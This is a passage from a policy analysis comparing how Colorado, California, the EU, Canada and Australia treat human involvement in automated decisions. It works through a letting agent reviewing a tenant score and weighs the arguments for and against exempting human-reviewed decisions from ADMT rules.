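The two standards define "de minimis" differently, which changes how an organisation can rebut the presumption. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", so showing that other factors mattered more is not enough. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it was not substantial, and an organisation can argue this by showing that other relevant information played a "significantly larger role".

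Standard 1 lists evidence that would help an organisation. The organisation could show that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before the output was available, never looked at the output, or decided against it. It could also show that the decision followed from some other documented and consistently applied rule, such as a minimum grade average. Any other persuasive evidence of independent judgment would also help.

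Under Standard 2, the organisation would show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial, relevant information other than the output, and that the decision was consistent with this information. The decision-maker would also need the authority to decide on that basis and enough understanding of the subject to do so. It does not matter when the decision-maker formed a view.

Standard 1 is the more natural reading of the statute. Lawyers use "de minimis" for things too small to bother with, and a factor can be bigger than that and still be well short of substantial. If the legislature had wanted the Act to apply only to substantial factors, it could have used that word. Standard 2 is easier to defend as a reading of the statute's other condition, that the output must affect the outcome, because a decision firmly based on other information might well have been the same without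 the output.

### The letting agent under each standard

If the agent sees the score of 52 and the file on one screen, reads both and rejects the applicant, the presumption applies under both standards. The score is about this applicant, the agent reviewed it before deciding, and the rejection is consistent with it.

Under Standard 1, the landlord would struggle to rebut it, because the agent saw the score, agreed with it and had recorded no earlier view. Reading the file helps, because under the proposal it matters whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the output. But unless the landlord had a separate written rule that settled the case, only the catch-all example is left, and it is hard to think of evidence that would satisfy it. The agent could say that they would have rejected the applicant anyway, but an agent anchored by the score might say the same and believe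 it. Notes made at the time that explain the rejection using facts in the file would be somewhat better evidence, as would a history of departing from scores.

The same landlord has a good chance under Standard 2. The credit history and the eviction case are information other than the score, and the short credit history supports a rejection. If the agent can accept applicants below 60 without asking head office, and understands what a dropped eviction case means, the landlord has an argument on every point. Unlike California's rule, Standard 2 would not require the agent to know how to interpret the score.

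The landlord's argument could still fail because Standard 2 refers to other information "independent of the ADMT output". The credit history and the eviction case are independent in the sense that the score did not create them. If that is enough, most side-by-side decisions by competent staff could fall outside the Act. But the tool calculated the score from those records, and an agent who rereads them learns nothing that the tool had not already taken into account. A strict reading would require outside evidence, such as the letters from the two previous landlords.

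Under Standard 2, the decision should be consistent with the information the agent reviewed, and the two letters support accepting the applicant. An agent who reads them and rejects the applicant anyway gives the landlord a weaker rebuttal than an agent who never opens them. An investigator would presumably look at everything available, but a landlord who wanted easy rebuttals would still have little reason to invite such letters.

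Small changes in the agent's routine lead to quite different results:

| What the agent does | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the 52 and rejects | Covered | Covered, since the agent reviewed nothing else |
| Sees the 52 with the file and rejects | Presumed covered, and hard to rebut | Presumed covered, but a competent agent with authority can probably rebut it |
| Records a rejection based on the file, then sees the 52 | Rebuttable, because this is a listed example | Also rebuttable, since the record helps to prove an independent review |
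| Sees the 52, but rejects under a written rule against any recent eviction case | Rebuttable if the landlord always applies the rule | Not a listed example, and a mechanical rule is weak evidence of analysis |
| Sees the 52 with the file and accepts | No presumption | No presumption |

The written rule against eviction cases counts under Standard 1 because the purpose is to find out whether the tool influenced the decision, and a crude rule that ignores the tool proves that it didn't. It is still a strange rule to favour, since it would reject this applicant over a case that the landlord dropped, without the agent exercising any judgment.

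The requirement that the decision match the output is also hard to apply in practice, because a landlord has to give notice before using the tool but cannot know whether the decision will match until the agent has made it. A cautious landlord would post the notice for everyone.

### From the August proposal to the adopted rules

The department published an interim draft on 6 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the draft's choice of Standard 2. The draft also borrowed from Standard 1 by recognising consistently applied cut-offs as a ground for rebuttal, alongside independent review and other evidence from the time of the decision. It kept the presumption and the condition that the outcome match the output. The Chamber objected that a trained reviewer who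 independently reached the same conclusion as the tool would still fall under the presumption.

At the department's public hearing on 26 October, business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked the attorney general to revisit the rules, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported. They were concerned about conflicts with existing laws and about how little time they had to comply. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, testified that many of the draft rules would let organisations continue to avoid responsibility.

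The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters. They were not yet final as of 3 December. The rules keep the presumption, which still applies when an organisation reviews a score or recommendation "before or during the decision-making process". Much of the evidence that can rebut it comes from Standard 2, namely an independent review of substantial information other than the output, by someone with authority and expertise. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence, as it did under Standard 1.

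Under the adopted rules, an organisation can also point to evidence that the decision-maker "had the time reasonably necessary" for the review. Neither August standard mentioned time. California's privacy agency considers a similar requirement implicit in its own rule, but Colorado's rules state it explicitly. A landlord would find it hard to show that a letting agent had enough time if the agent had forty files to clear before lunch.

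Staney describes an example in the rules that resembles the letting agent's case. A hiring manager interviews every candidate, reviews their work samples and looks at an AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding. The employer can probably rebut it if the manager can provide evidence of the review. But an employer cannot rebut the presumption if its manager simply picks the highest-ranked candidate and checks no other information.

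The hiring manager's work samples and interviews may well be evidence that the tool did not have, while the letting agent has only the tool's inputs. The hiring example therefore supports a landlord whose agent phoned the applicant's previous landlords better than one whose agent reread the credit report. But the rule's phrase "other than the ADMT output" does not exclude inputs, so the second landlord can still make the argument.

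Colorado's law is therefore closer to California's than it appears from the two statutes. In both states, a decision can fall outside the rules on ADMT if a competent person with authority analysed other information before making it. The main difference is that Colorado presumes the score mattered once the decision-maker has seen it, and an organisation needs evidence about the individual decision to avoid the duties. This is better than an exemption that an organisation can claim by describing its workflow, although an applicant who receives no disclosure is unlikely to ask for that evidence.

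#### When Colorado's rules will apply

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its commencement clause does not make that date conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules by then, although Davis Polk described it that way. Early enforcement may be light. Crenshaw quotes a promise, from a letter accompanying the interim draft, to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust, but complains that a policy statement of this kind would not bind the attorney general.

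xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, added to the uncertainty by suing over the 2024 act in April 2026, before the legislature replaced it. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was suspended, and Staney writes that a court order keeps it on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. Both treat the hold as applying to the new law, but xAI challenged the old one, so it would be risky for a landlord to assume that the order protects anyone who ignores the 2026 Act in January.

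### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses almost the same phrase as Colorado's but applies it to the product. The Act lists uses of AI that are presumptively high-risk, among them recruitment, education, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list escapes the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

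- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The condition about detecting patterns covers tools that check a person's finished work. The Act's preamble gives the example of a system that compares marks a teacher has already given with the teacher's usual grading pattern and flags possible inconsistencies for review.

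This resembles a human-first decision, but the grading tool examines the teacher's marking habits, while a tenant score evaluates the applicant. Under Article 6(3), a listed system that profiles people, as a tenant score does, is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. An agent's recorded judgment is good evidence for a landlord in Colorado, but it would not change the classification of a tenant-scoring system in the EU.

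The list includes systems that evaluate creditworthiness, and the preamble connects credit scores with access to housing, so a tenant score based largely on credit history might well count, although the list doesn't name private renting. If it does count, the agent's diligence doesn't affect whether the Act applies, because the supplier classifies the system by its intended purpose before any agent uses it. A supplier that thinks Article 6(3) exempts its product must document why and register the system in an EU database.

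Human involvement becomes a duty once a system is high-risk. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it, interpret its output and override it, and must enable them to stay aware of automation bias. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. People significantly affected by certain decisions that the organisation based on the output can ask for an explanation, even if a person took part in the decision.

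These rules have not yet been tested in practice. The high-risk duties for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in another part of its digital omnibus package, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the start to 2 December 2027. The agreed date is generally 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU product-safety laws already regulate.

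Classifying the product has an advantage over Colorado's method, because nobody needs to reconstruct an agent's reasoning. But it treats an agent who looks briefly at a score while relying on ten other documents the same as one who follows the score every time, since both are using a high-risk system. Applying heavy duties to both is easier to justify for credit scores than for every tool that Colorado covers.

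### Canada's directive on automated decisions

Canada's rules for federal departments have covered assisted decisions since 2019. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making defines an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces" the judgment of human decision-makers. A benefits officer who sees a score beside a claimant's file is therefore using a covered system, even if the officer signs every decision.

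Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns one of four impact levels. Level I is for decisions with small, easily reversed effects, and Level IV is for decisions with very serious and lasting effects. The duties, which include notice, explanation, testing and outside review, increase with the level.

The level also determines how much human involvement the directive requires. At Levels I and II, a department may let the system decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process and a human must make the final decision. These are also the cases where exempting decisions with human involvement would do the most damage. A department that puts an officer in charge of a Level III decision must still meet the directive's other requirements, including giving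 an explanation to the person affected.

Using the impact level also means the department doesn't have to measure how much the officer relied on the score in each case. The stakes of a decision are easier to judge in advance than the score's influence on it, although the department answers the questionnaire about its own project and may have reasons to prefer a low level. The directive is an internal policy that binds government departments, so a Canadian renter can't use it against a private landlord.

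### Australia's duty to describe assisted decisions

Australia's rule requires much less and applies to private companies as well as federal agencies. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act requires an organisation to describe certain automated decisions in its privacy policy. This applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests.

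A tenant score that the agent consults before rejecting an applicant would probably qualify, because it exists to inform that decision and refusing someone a home is significant. A program that only stores application forms would not. For programs between these two, organisations will have to decide for themselves what "substantially" means. This resembles the problem with "de minimis" in Colorado, but a wrong answer harms the applicant less than it would there, because this duty only concerns a public document.

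The policy must state what kinds of personal information the programs use. It must also list the kinds of decisions that programs make alone and, separately, the kinds in which a program does something substantially and directly related to the decision. If a landlord adds a human agent to a process that was fully automated, the decision moves to the second list but stays in the policy.

This rule does not entitle applicants to individual notice, an explanation of their score, or a review by a person. A renter could learn from a large letting company's policy that it uses scores to choose tenants, but not that their own score was 52. The Privacy Act also exempts most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less, so it does not cover many private landlords.

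## The case for the exemption

Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, led the campaign for Proposition 24, the 2020 ballot measure that set up the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), and later joined the agency's board. At a meeting in March 2024, he opposed its draft rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), which covered software that "substantially facilitates" human decisions as well as software that replaces them. According to the transcript (CPPA, 2024), Mactaggart thought people should know if an algorithm alone had refused them a loan, and should be able to appeal. But he called it "crazy" that, under the draft, a loan officer who spent a long time on an application and looked at several software outputs would also have been using ADMT.

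The board advanced the draft anyway, by three votes to two, as Consumer Watchdog's *Are Draft AI Regs Too Strong or Too Weak?* reported. A year later it was considering three narrower definitions, including one limited to solely automated decisions, according to Privacy World's *The Future for California's Latest Generation of Privacy Regulations Is Uncertain* (2025). The narrower definition that became law is close to Mactaggart's position.

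Trade groups have made similar objections in California and Colorado. Mactaggart and these groups make five arguments between them, some about legal principle and others that depend on checkable facts.

### What the file adds

Supporters of an exemption disagree about how much a person has to do. *US states debate 'human in the loop' exemption in proposed AI legislation* (Miller, 2025) describes technology lobbyists asking states to exempt systems that involve people in their training, evaluation and operation. Depending on the wording, a system might qualify even if nobody looked at an applicant's case. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that a decision is not automated if a human can overturn it (CalChamber, 2025). CTA, a trade association for consumer technology companies, asked Colorado to exempt outputs independently reviewed by a person with authority to override them.

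The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026) lists signs that a person is meaningfully involved, such as being allowed to look at the relevant information, weigh other factors, and accept, change or refuse the tool's recommendation. CCIA (2026) would also ask whether the person "actually exercises discretion".

Because of the side-by-side condition, this position doesn't exempt every decision that a person signs. Under CalChamber's test, a letting agent who sees only the score of 52 could count as the decision-maker if they can overturn the result. But an agent who knows nothing else about the applicant has no grounds for overturning it. The credit history and the eviction case give the agent at least some basis for disagreeing with the score. None of these groups proposes exactly this condition, but their arguments are much stronger when the person has the applicant's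 file.

### The person with the file is the decision-maker

If a person has the relevant information and the authority to settle a case, that person decides it. A loan officer who has the applicant's file and may ignore the score therefore makes the lending decision. The law already governs lending decisions that people make, so this one doesn't need a second set of rules just because the officer consulted a computer.

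CalChamber made a narrower version of this argument, about the agency's powers. California's privacy statute authorised rules on "automated decisionmaking technology", and CalChamber argued that technology that can only support a decision does not make one. It cited the Cambridge Dictionary, which defines "automated" as not needing human control. The argument would not work in Colorado, where the legislature itself chose to cover tools that guide or assist decisions.

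The claim about existing law is strongest for credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates the use of credit reports, and both require lenders to notify applicants they turn down. Crenshaw asked Colorado to exclude credit underwriting that these laws already cover. Similarly, a doctor who follows bad advice from software can still be sued for malpractice.

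At the March 2024 meeting, Vinhcent Le, another member of the California board, warned that a company could claim its tool had not facilitated the decision. Existing law is also hard for applicants to use if they never hear about a score, because they can't show that it was discriminatory or that the officer hardly looked at the file. And a letting agent does not owe a rejected applicant the kind of duty a doctor owes a patient.

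Mactaggart told the board that Californians could already see and correct the data a business was using about them, and learn about the algorithm's logic. But that last right comes from the ADMT rules, so it would not apply to an exempt decision. The federal notices are a better answer, and they help some renters too, because a landlord who rejects someone because of a consumer report must tell that person so. They help less in hiring, where an employer can score applicants using its own data without having to give any comparable federal notice.

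Who counts as the decision-maker is a question of legal principle that no experiment will settle, but whether the score determined the result is a hard factual question. Le suggested as a rule of thumb that if about four-fifths of decisions match the tool's output, that might be a sign that the tool is substantially facilitating them. Crenshaw objects to this kind of inference because a careful person and an accurate tool will often agree. CCIA has a better test, which is whether the outcome would be the same without the output in the "substantial majority of cases". A landlord could try this by giving agents a sample of files without scores.

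### The person may know something the tool does not

The person using a tool often has information the tool lacks, and can act on it if they are free to ignore the output. They can then catch mistakes that software deciding alone would have made, which is a reason to treat the decision differently. CCIA gives the example of a hiring manager who reads an AI-written summary of an interview alongside their own notes. If the summary leaves out the candidate's best answer, the notes may include it. The letters from previous landlords could help the letting agent in the same way.

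A side-by-side decision can be made without any outside evidence, and such evidence can also make decisions worse. An agent who has met the applicant might be swayed by an accent, which the tool never processed. The U.S. Chamber itself argues in its letter that AI can "reduce human bias", which makes it harder to assume that more human discretion is good for applicants.

Supporters can reply that discrimination law already applies to a biased agent, whether or not the agent uses a score. They can also narrow the exemption to decisions in which other information mattered. CCIA would ask whether the output was one of several factors and whether others had "comparable weight". The Chamber supports Colorado's Standard 2, under which other information also matters, although the tool's inputs may count as that information.

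Limiting the exemption to cases where the person brings something new is a good answer, but it excludes some decisions in which the person sees the algorithm's output with its inputs, because seeing them would no longer be enough. Experiments can help show how often people have useful outside evidence and whether they use it well.

### Firms would have a reason to keep people involved

Having people read applicants' files costs money. If a firm has the same legal duties whether or not anyone reads the files, the law gives it no reason to pay for this. An exemption would give it one, so more applicants should get a decision from someone who has seen their file.

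In October, Crenshaw used this argument against Colorado's presumption of material influence, which applies when a person sees an output and then decides in line with it. The presumption "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it", Crenshaw wrote, and seems to remove the incentive to conduct human review.

The incentive would matter most to firms that already have the file but do not show it to the person deciding. WinnResidential, the property company in the Connecticut case, hid criminal records from its on-site managers. It might have left the records visible if doing so had exempted it from other legal duties. The change would have been easy, and the manager would have seen that the charge was only pending.

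However, a firm will only involve people as much as the test requires, and many firms may already do enough. Given how organisations work today, it would be easier to escape Colorado's Act under Standard 2 than under Standard 1, according to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026). If a landlord's existing routine qualifies, the landlord has no reason to improve it, and applicants lose their notice and get nothing in return. A legislature that wants human oversight can also require it directly, as the EU's AI Act will for high-risk systems.

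Crenshaw responds by proposing a test based on the quality of the review. Colorado would drop the condition that the outcome match the algorithm's output and instead ask whether the decision-maker had authority, understood the subject, independently reviewed relevant information and could reject the result. A firm would then have to organise a proper review to qualify for the exemption. Supporters could add that firms can also treat compulsory oversight as a formality.

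This seems right, but a firm could still show an agent the file without giving the agent time to read it. The argument also depends on a prediction about how firms will behave, which researchers could test by surveying screening practices before and after January 2027, when California's and Colorado's rules both apply. The survey would show whether firms gave staff more access to files or only relabelled what they already did.

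### A wide law would cover ordinary software

People now use software in almost every important decision, so a law that applies whenever an output influences someone will cover a lot of harmless software. Firms will then spend money on notices and assessments that protect hardly anyone. Supporters of the exemption would prefer to regulate only the cases in which software takes over the decision.

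Mactaggart told the California board that its draft would regulate "all software". When the chair, Jennifer Urban, pointed out that it covered only significant decisions, he listed housing, finance, education, employment and healthcare, and said, "You're talking about the economy." Lydia de la Torre, a board member who also taught, asked whether the spreadsheet she used to combine students' grades and class participation would count. Urban thought not, because de la Torre had set the standard and the spreadsheet only did the maths, but the question shows how uncertain people were about the definition. CalChamber gave the example of a program that checks benefits applications for missing sections so that a case manager can ask for them.

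CCIA's version is more troubling because it suggests that a broad law could hurt the people it is meant to protect. CCIA argues that if every change to a work schedule triggered Colorado's notice requirement and right to human review, employers would have to spread their reviewers across many trivial cases, and someone who had lost a job would get less attention.

But legislators can exclude ordinary tools and minor decisions without exempting scores, and Colorado's Act already excludes many such tools by name. A tenant score is not one of these ordinary tools, and refusing someone a home is not a minor decision. Le similarly told Mactaggart that Californians need stronger rights in exactly the areas of life on Mactaggart's list.

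Mactaggart disliked laws that cover nearly everything and then add many exceptions. He preferred to tailor the definition to the problem, which is reasonable but hard to do. Le said he had been asking industry for better wording for three years and had rarely received any. When he did, it relied on phrases such as a human "meaningfully" making the decision, which raised the same questions.

The available figures do little to show how much a wide law costs. Crenshaw complained in October that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate. Citizen Portal's *CPPA adopts automated‑decision and cybersecurity audit rules after contentious public comment* reports that California's revisions cut the agency's estimate of direct costs from more than $10 billion to about $4.8 billion over ten years. But the agency also phased in cybersecurity audits and dropped some rules on advertising, so it is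 unclear how much of the reduction came from narrowing the definition of ADMT. The costs of a wide law also have to be weighed against what applicants would lose under a narrower one, which is harder to estimate in dollars.

### Similar thresholds would be cheaper to follow

A large employer might use the same screening tool in California, Colorado and Germany. If the three places set different thresholds for human involvement, the employer has to classify the same process three times and perhaps redesign it. The GDPR and California's rules already lift some duties when a person is meaningfully involved. Supporters conclude that a state adopting a similar threshold would save firms money with little harm to the public.

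CCIA says that Colorado's lower threshold creates different duties for firms "without a commensurate gain in consumer protection". CalChamber could cite Proposition 24, which called for compatibility with other jurisdictions' privacy laws where this would advance consumer privacy and business compliance. Crenshaw noted in September that deadlines also differed, with Colorado's proposed rules giving firms ten business days to answer certain requests for information, compared with 45 calendar days in California.

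A common threshold would probably save firms money, but that isn't a reason to choose any particular one, since firms would also save if every state copied Colorado's 2026 Act. A state recommended as a model can also change its law. In 2024 Mactaggart recommended Colorado's approach because its privacy rules let a business refuse an opt-out when a person was involved. Two years later Colorado passed the Act that these trade groups now describe as unusually broad. Even with identical thresholds, state laws would still differ in many ways. Zweifel-Keegan points out that Colorado's Act covers insurance and public benefits, which California's rules do not, as well as some decisions about prices and terms.

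The trade groups reply that states do not need identical laws. Crenshaw and CCIA both propose safe harbours, under which Colorado would treat a firm as compliant if it followed a similar law elsewhere. Safe harbours are sensible when the other law gives people comparable protection. But Crenshaw's list of suitable laws includes Article 22 of the GDPR, which imposes no duties on a decision with meaningful human involvement. A landlord whose agent properly reviewed the file could therefore comply with Article 22 without telling the applicant anything. A German applicant could still use other parts of the GDPR to ask for a copy of the data, but an applicant in Colorado might have no equivalent right under the state's privacy statute.

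## The case against the exemption

Trade unions, consumer groups and legal scholars have all objected to treating a person's involvement as grounds for exempting a decision. They disagree about how useful that person can be, but they all doubt that a legislature can infer much about how applicants will fare from the person's freedom to ignore a score.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen relied on a person's discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" involvement without defining it precisely. Green objects that legislators assumed people could oversee algorithms, when most research suggested they could not, and that this assumption made faulty tools look safe to use. California and Colorado have since given more detail on what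 counts as involvement, which weakens the complaint about vague wording. But several of the critics' arguments would hold even if letting agents were fairly good at catching errors.

### A person working with a tool

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that a person working with an algorithm forms a new system with its own problems. People understand context and can bend a rule, while software is fast and consistent, but the system can just as easily combine a person's slowness and prejudice with a machine's rigidity. The paper calls the assumption that it will have the strengths of both the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers have used since 1951 to divide up tasks.

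One reason is that the tool changes the agent's job. Besides judging whether an applicant will pay the rent, the agent now has to judge whether the score of 52 on the screen is wrong. Green thinks judging a prediction is harder than making one, particularly when the organisation bought the tool because it predicts better than the staff do.

Ignoring the tool can also be risky for the person who does it. Crootof and colleagues describe an algorithm that many American states require doctors to consult before prescribing controlled drugs such as opioids. A doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high-risk score may face prosecution for overprescribing, even though the company behind the algorithm insists that its score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. A letting agent risks much less, but will probably have to explain accepting a tenant who scored 52 and stopped paying, whereas nobody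 will ask about a good tenant the agent turned away.

Green also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court relied on judges' discretion to limit the score's influence, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without it. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that changes no sentences, because it cannot improve sentencing. A similar objection applies to a landlord who buys tenant scores and then says they do not affect decisions. The landlord could fairly answer that the score only saves time, a benefit Green's argument overlooks. But if it saves time because the agent reads less of the file, it has still affected the decision.

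An algorithm's influence is not always harmful, though. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. People working without a tool can be arbitrary. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which juvenile court judges gave longer sentences, on average, in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost. A score may help applicants if it reduces the effect of an agent's prejudice or bad mood.

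People can also improve on a bad tool. Michigan used software called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud, often with no human involvement. An audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still a good reason to involve a person, but a 44% error rate is a reason not to exempt every decision in which a person takes part.

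These replies show that scores and reviewers can both be useful, but not that an applicant needs less protection when both are present. Even if a score is usually right and the agent was sensible to consult it, an applicant whose score reflects someone else's eviction case needs to find that out.

### Firms that exempt themselves

The firm that benefits from the exemption is the first to decide whether a person's involvement was good enough to qualify. EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment, Cybersecurity* (2025), which dozens of unions and advocacy groups signed, argued that California's narrower definition would let an employer "self-certify itself out of coverage" by concluding that its tool did not replace human judgment. Because the employer would not have to tell workers or the state's privacy agency about the tool, neither could challenge that conclusion.

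EPIC also cited a preliminary estimate by the agency's staff that only 10% of the firms covered by California's privacy law would be subject to the rules on automated decisions. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the exemption, because the draft had also narrowed the list of significant decisions, and some firms may use no relevant tools. The coalition exaggerated when it said that "even a modicum of human involvement" would be enough, because a token reviewer would not meet the rule's requirements.

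A stricter test does not help much if nobody checks whether firms meet it. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* warns about people who monitor decisions "in name only", and cites TechEquity's example of the health insurer Cigna, which had doctors sign off on denials that software had prepared. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim and denied more than 300,000. No doctor can analyse a claim in 1.2 seconds, so this process should fail California's test. But the public learned of it from journalists, and a patient with a denial letter signed by a doctor would have had no reason to suspect that the claim had been handled this way.

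The exemption can also affect how firms design their products. Crootof and colleagues describe how Duke University worked closely with regulators to ensure that its Sepsis Watch system, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, counted as decision support rather than a diagnostic device. Duke did nothing underhanded, and keeping a clinician involved may well have been the better design, but the case shows that developers notice where the line is and design products to fall on the less regulated side.

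Firms apply most laws to themselves before any official looks, as a defender of the exemption could point out. They decide, for example, whether a worker is an employee and whether an expense is deductible. Those systems work tolerably well because the worker knows about the job and the tax authority receives a return. An exempt decision may leave no comparable trace outside the firm. A legislature could fix this without abolishing the exemption by making firms file a short statement of which tools they consider exempt and why. The EU's AI Act already has a similar requirement for suppliers who say a listed system is not high-risk.

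### What a rejected applicant never learns

Applicants usually need to know that a score exists before they can do anything about it. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay told Colorado in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that without specific disclosures, people would have to prove both that a firm had used a tool and that the tool had affected the decision. The right to correct wrong data would be useless to someone who had not seen the data. The groups also asked the state to make clear that a human "rubber stamp" at the end does not exempt a decision from the law.

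The groups present this as a matter of fairness, but notice also helps to find errors. The applicant in the rental example is best placed to spot a mistake in the file, because they know that the landlord dropped the eviction case and that the previous rent arrived on time. An exemption that removes notice also removes this check.

Landlords have a good argument for the exemption. A landlord who rejects applicants on instinct usually doesn't have to explain the decision to them, so it seems odd to impose new duties on one who consults a report and then thinks about it. If the landlord's agent really made the decision, a sentence giving the agent's reasons might also help the applicant more than a page about software.

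A wrong record at a screening company can follow an applicant to every landlord who buys its reports, whereas a landlord's instinct affects only the people who apply to that landlord. Each new leasing agent may read the file carefully and reach the same mistaken view. This is a strong reason to tell applicants what is in the file, even when the agent has done nothing wrong. Applicants would lose the most from the exemption where federal law does not already require such notice, such as when an employer scores them with its own data.

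California's experience also shows that people may not get useful notice even when the rules cover a decision. EPIC complained that the 2025 draft no longer required firms to tell people when they had used a tool in a decision that went against them. A fast-food worker whom an algorithm had selected for dismissal would have to guess that it was involved before asking for details. The draft also dropped the right to see the actual output. These faults lie in the duties themselves rather than in which decisions are exempt.

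### Who takes the blame

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people merely rubber-stamp software's decisions. One of Wagner's examples is an algorithm that selects airline passengers for border police to search. The officers can ignore it in theory but are very unlikely to do so. They are personally liable for a mistaken search, but Wagner found no framework for holding the software's developers liable.

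In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) explains that when an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse whose job is to check a medical chatbot. When the chatbot recommends a drug that the patient should not take, the nurse gets the blame for missing the error.

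Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him to the wrong person. The three companies that supplied the system and the police chief all blamed the people who had used it. The chief called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that the detective and a commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators were clearly careless, but they had not chosen to give the department such inaccurate software.

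A human-involvement exemption could make this worse. To claim it, a firm needs a record that a particular employee reviewed the evidence and made an independent judgment. That record would also be useful to the firm or the tool's supplier if the decision turned out to be wrong. In Colorado, where a developer's share of liability for discrimination depends on how much its tool influenced the decision, evidence that the agent decided independently could help the landlord avoid giving notice and the screening company avoid paying.

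How observers divide blame is less clear than Elish's metaphor suggests. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) supports the metaphor, finding that people shifted responsibility onto the human in a human-AI team even though the scenario gave them no reason to. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews earlier experiments whose results were mixed. In one, people blamed an automated driver less than its human partner when both had made a mistake, while in another they blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

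Legal liability often works differently from blame. The agent may lose a job over a process that head office designed, but an employer usually has to pay for the mistakes its employees make at work, so a rejected renter would normally sue the landlord, not the agent. In the Connecticut case, the appeals court also held the landlord responsible and not the screening company. In private housing, the worry about suppliers therefore seems better founded than the worry that employers will escape liability altogether.

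### A pattern that no single file shows

A person who reviews one case at a time cannot see some of a tool's faults. Suppose that a screening tool rejects 5% of the applicants in group A who would have paid the rent, and 10% of such applicants in group B. This is a serious disparity, but it can be seen only by comparing many cases.

A letting agent might handle applications from 40 good tenants in each group over a year. On average, the tool would wrongly reject two from group A and four from group B. Even if the agent recognised every mistake, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing at least as many in group A as in group B. An auditor would need around 435 good tenants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

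In reality, the agent cannot recognise every mistake, because rejected applicants never get the chance to show that they would have paid. The agent also may not know which group an applicant belongs to.

Nor does careful reading necessarily remove the disparity. The table shows what happens if the agent corrects some of the wrongful rejections.

| What the agent corrects | Good tenants still rejected, group A | Good tenants still rejected, group B | Group B's rate compared with group A's |
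|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 10% | Twice as high |
| Half of the mistakes in each group | 2.5% | 5% | Twice as high |
| 60% of the mistakes in group A, 40% in group B | 2% | 6% | Three times as high |

An agent who corrects half of the tool's mistakes in each group does a lot of good, but people in group B are still twice as likely to lose a flat unfairly. Crootof and colleagues list correcting bias among nine roles that legislators might want a person in the loop to play, but a person looking at one file is poorly placed to correct this kind of bias.

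When a landlord uses no tool, an agent's own prejudice is just as hard to see in a single rejection, and it is much harder to audit. An investigator can run a tool on thousands of old applications to see how it treats each group, but cannot do that with an agent. This counts in favour of using tools, but it also means that a law exempting them gives up an unusually good opportunity to look for discrimination.

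A law with broad coverage may also lack checks for discrimination. Besides dropping impact assessments, Colorado's new Act removed a duty to report known or foreseeable risks of discrimination to the attorney general, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*. EPIC and its partners have asked the state to require risk assessments before firms use a tool. The argument from patterns supports that request whether a person or the software makes the final decision. A law could exempt a landlord from other duties and still require the screening company to test its scores.

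### Evidence before use

Green's alternative, institutional oversight, moves the main check from the individual decision to the agency's choice of tool. Green does not want governments to give up on algorithms or remove the people who oversee them.

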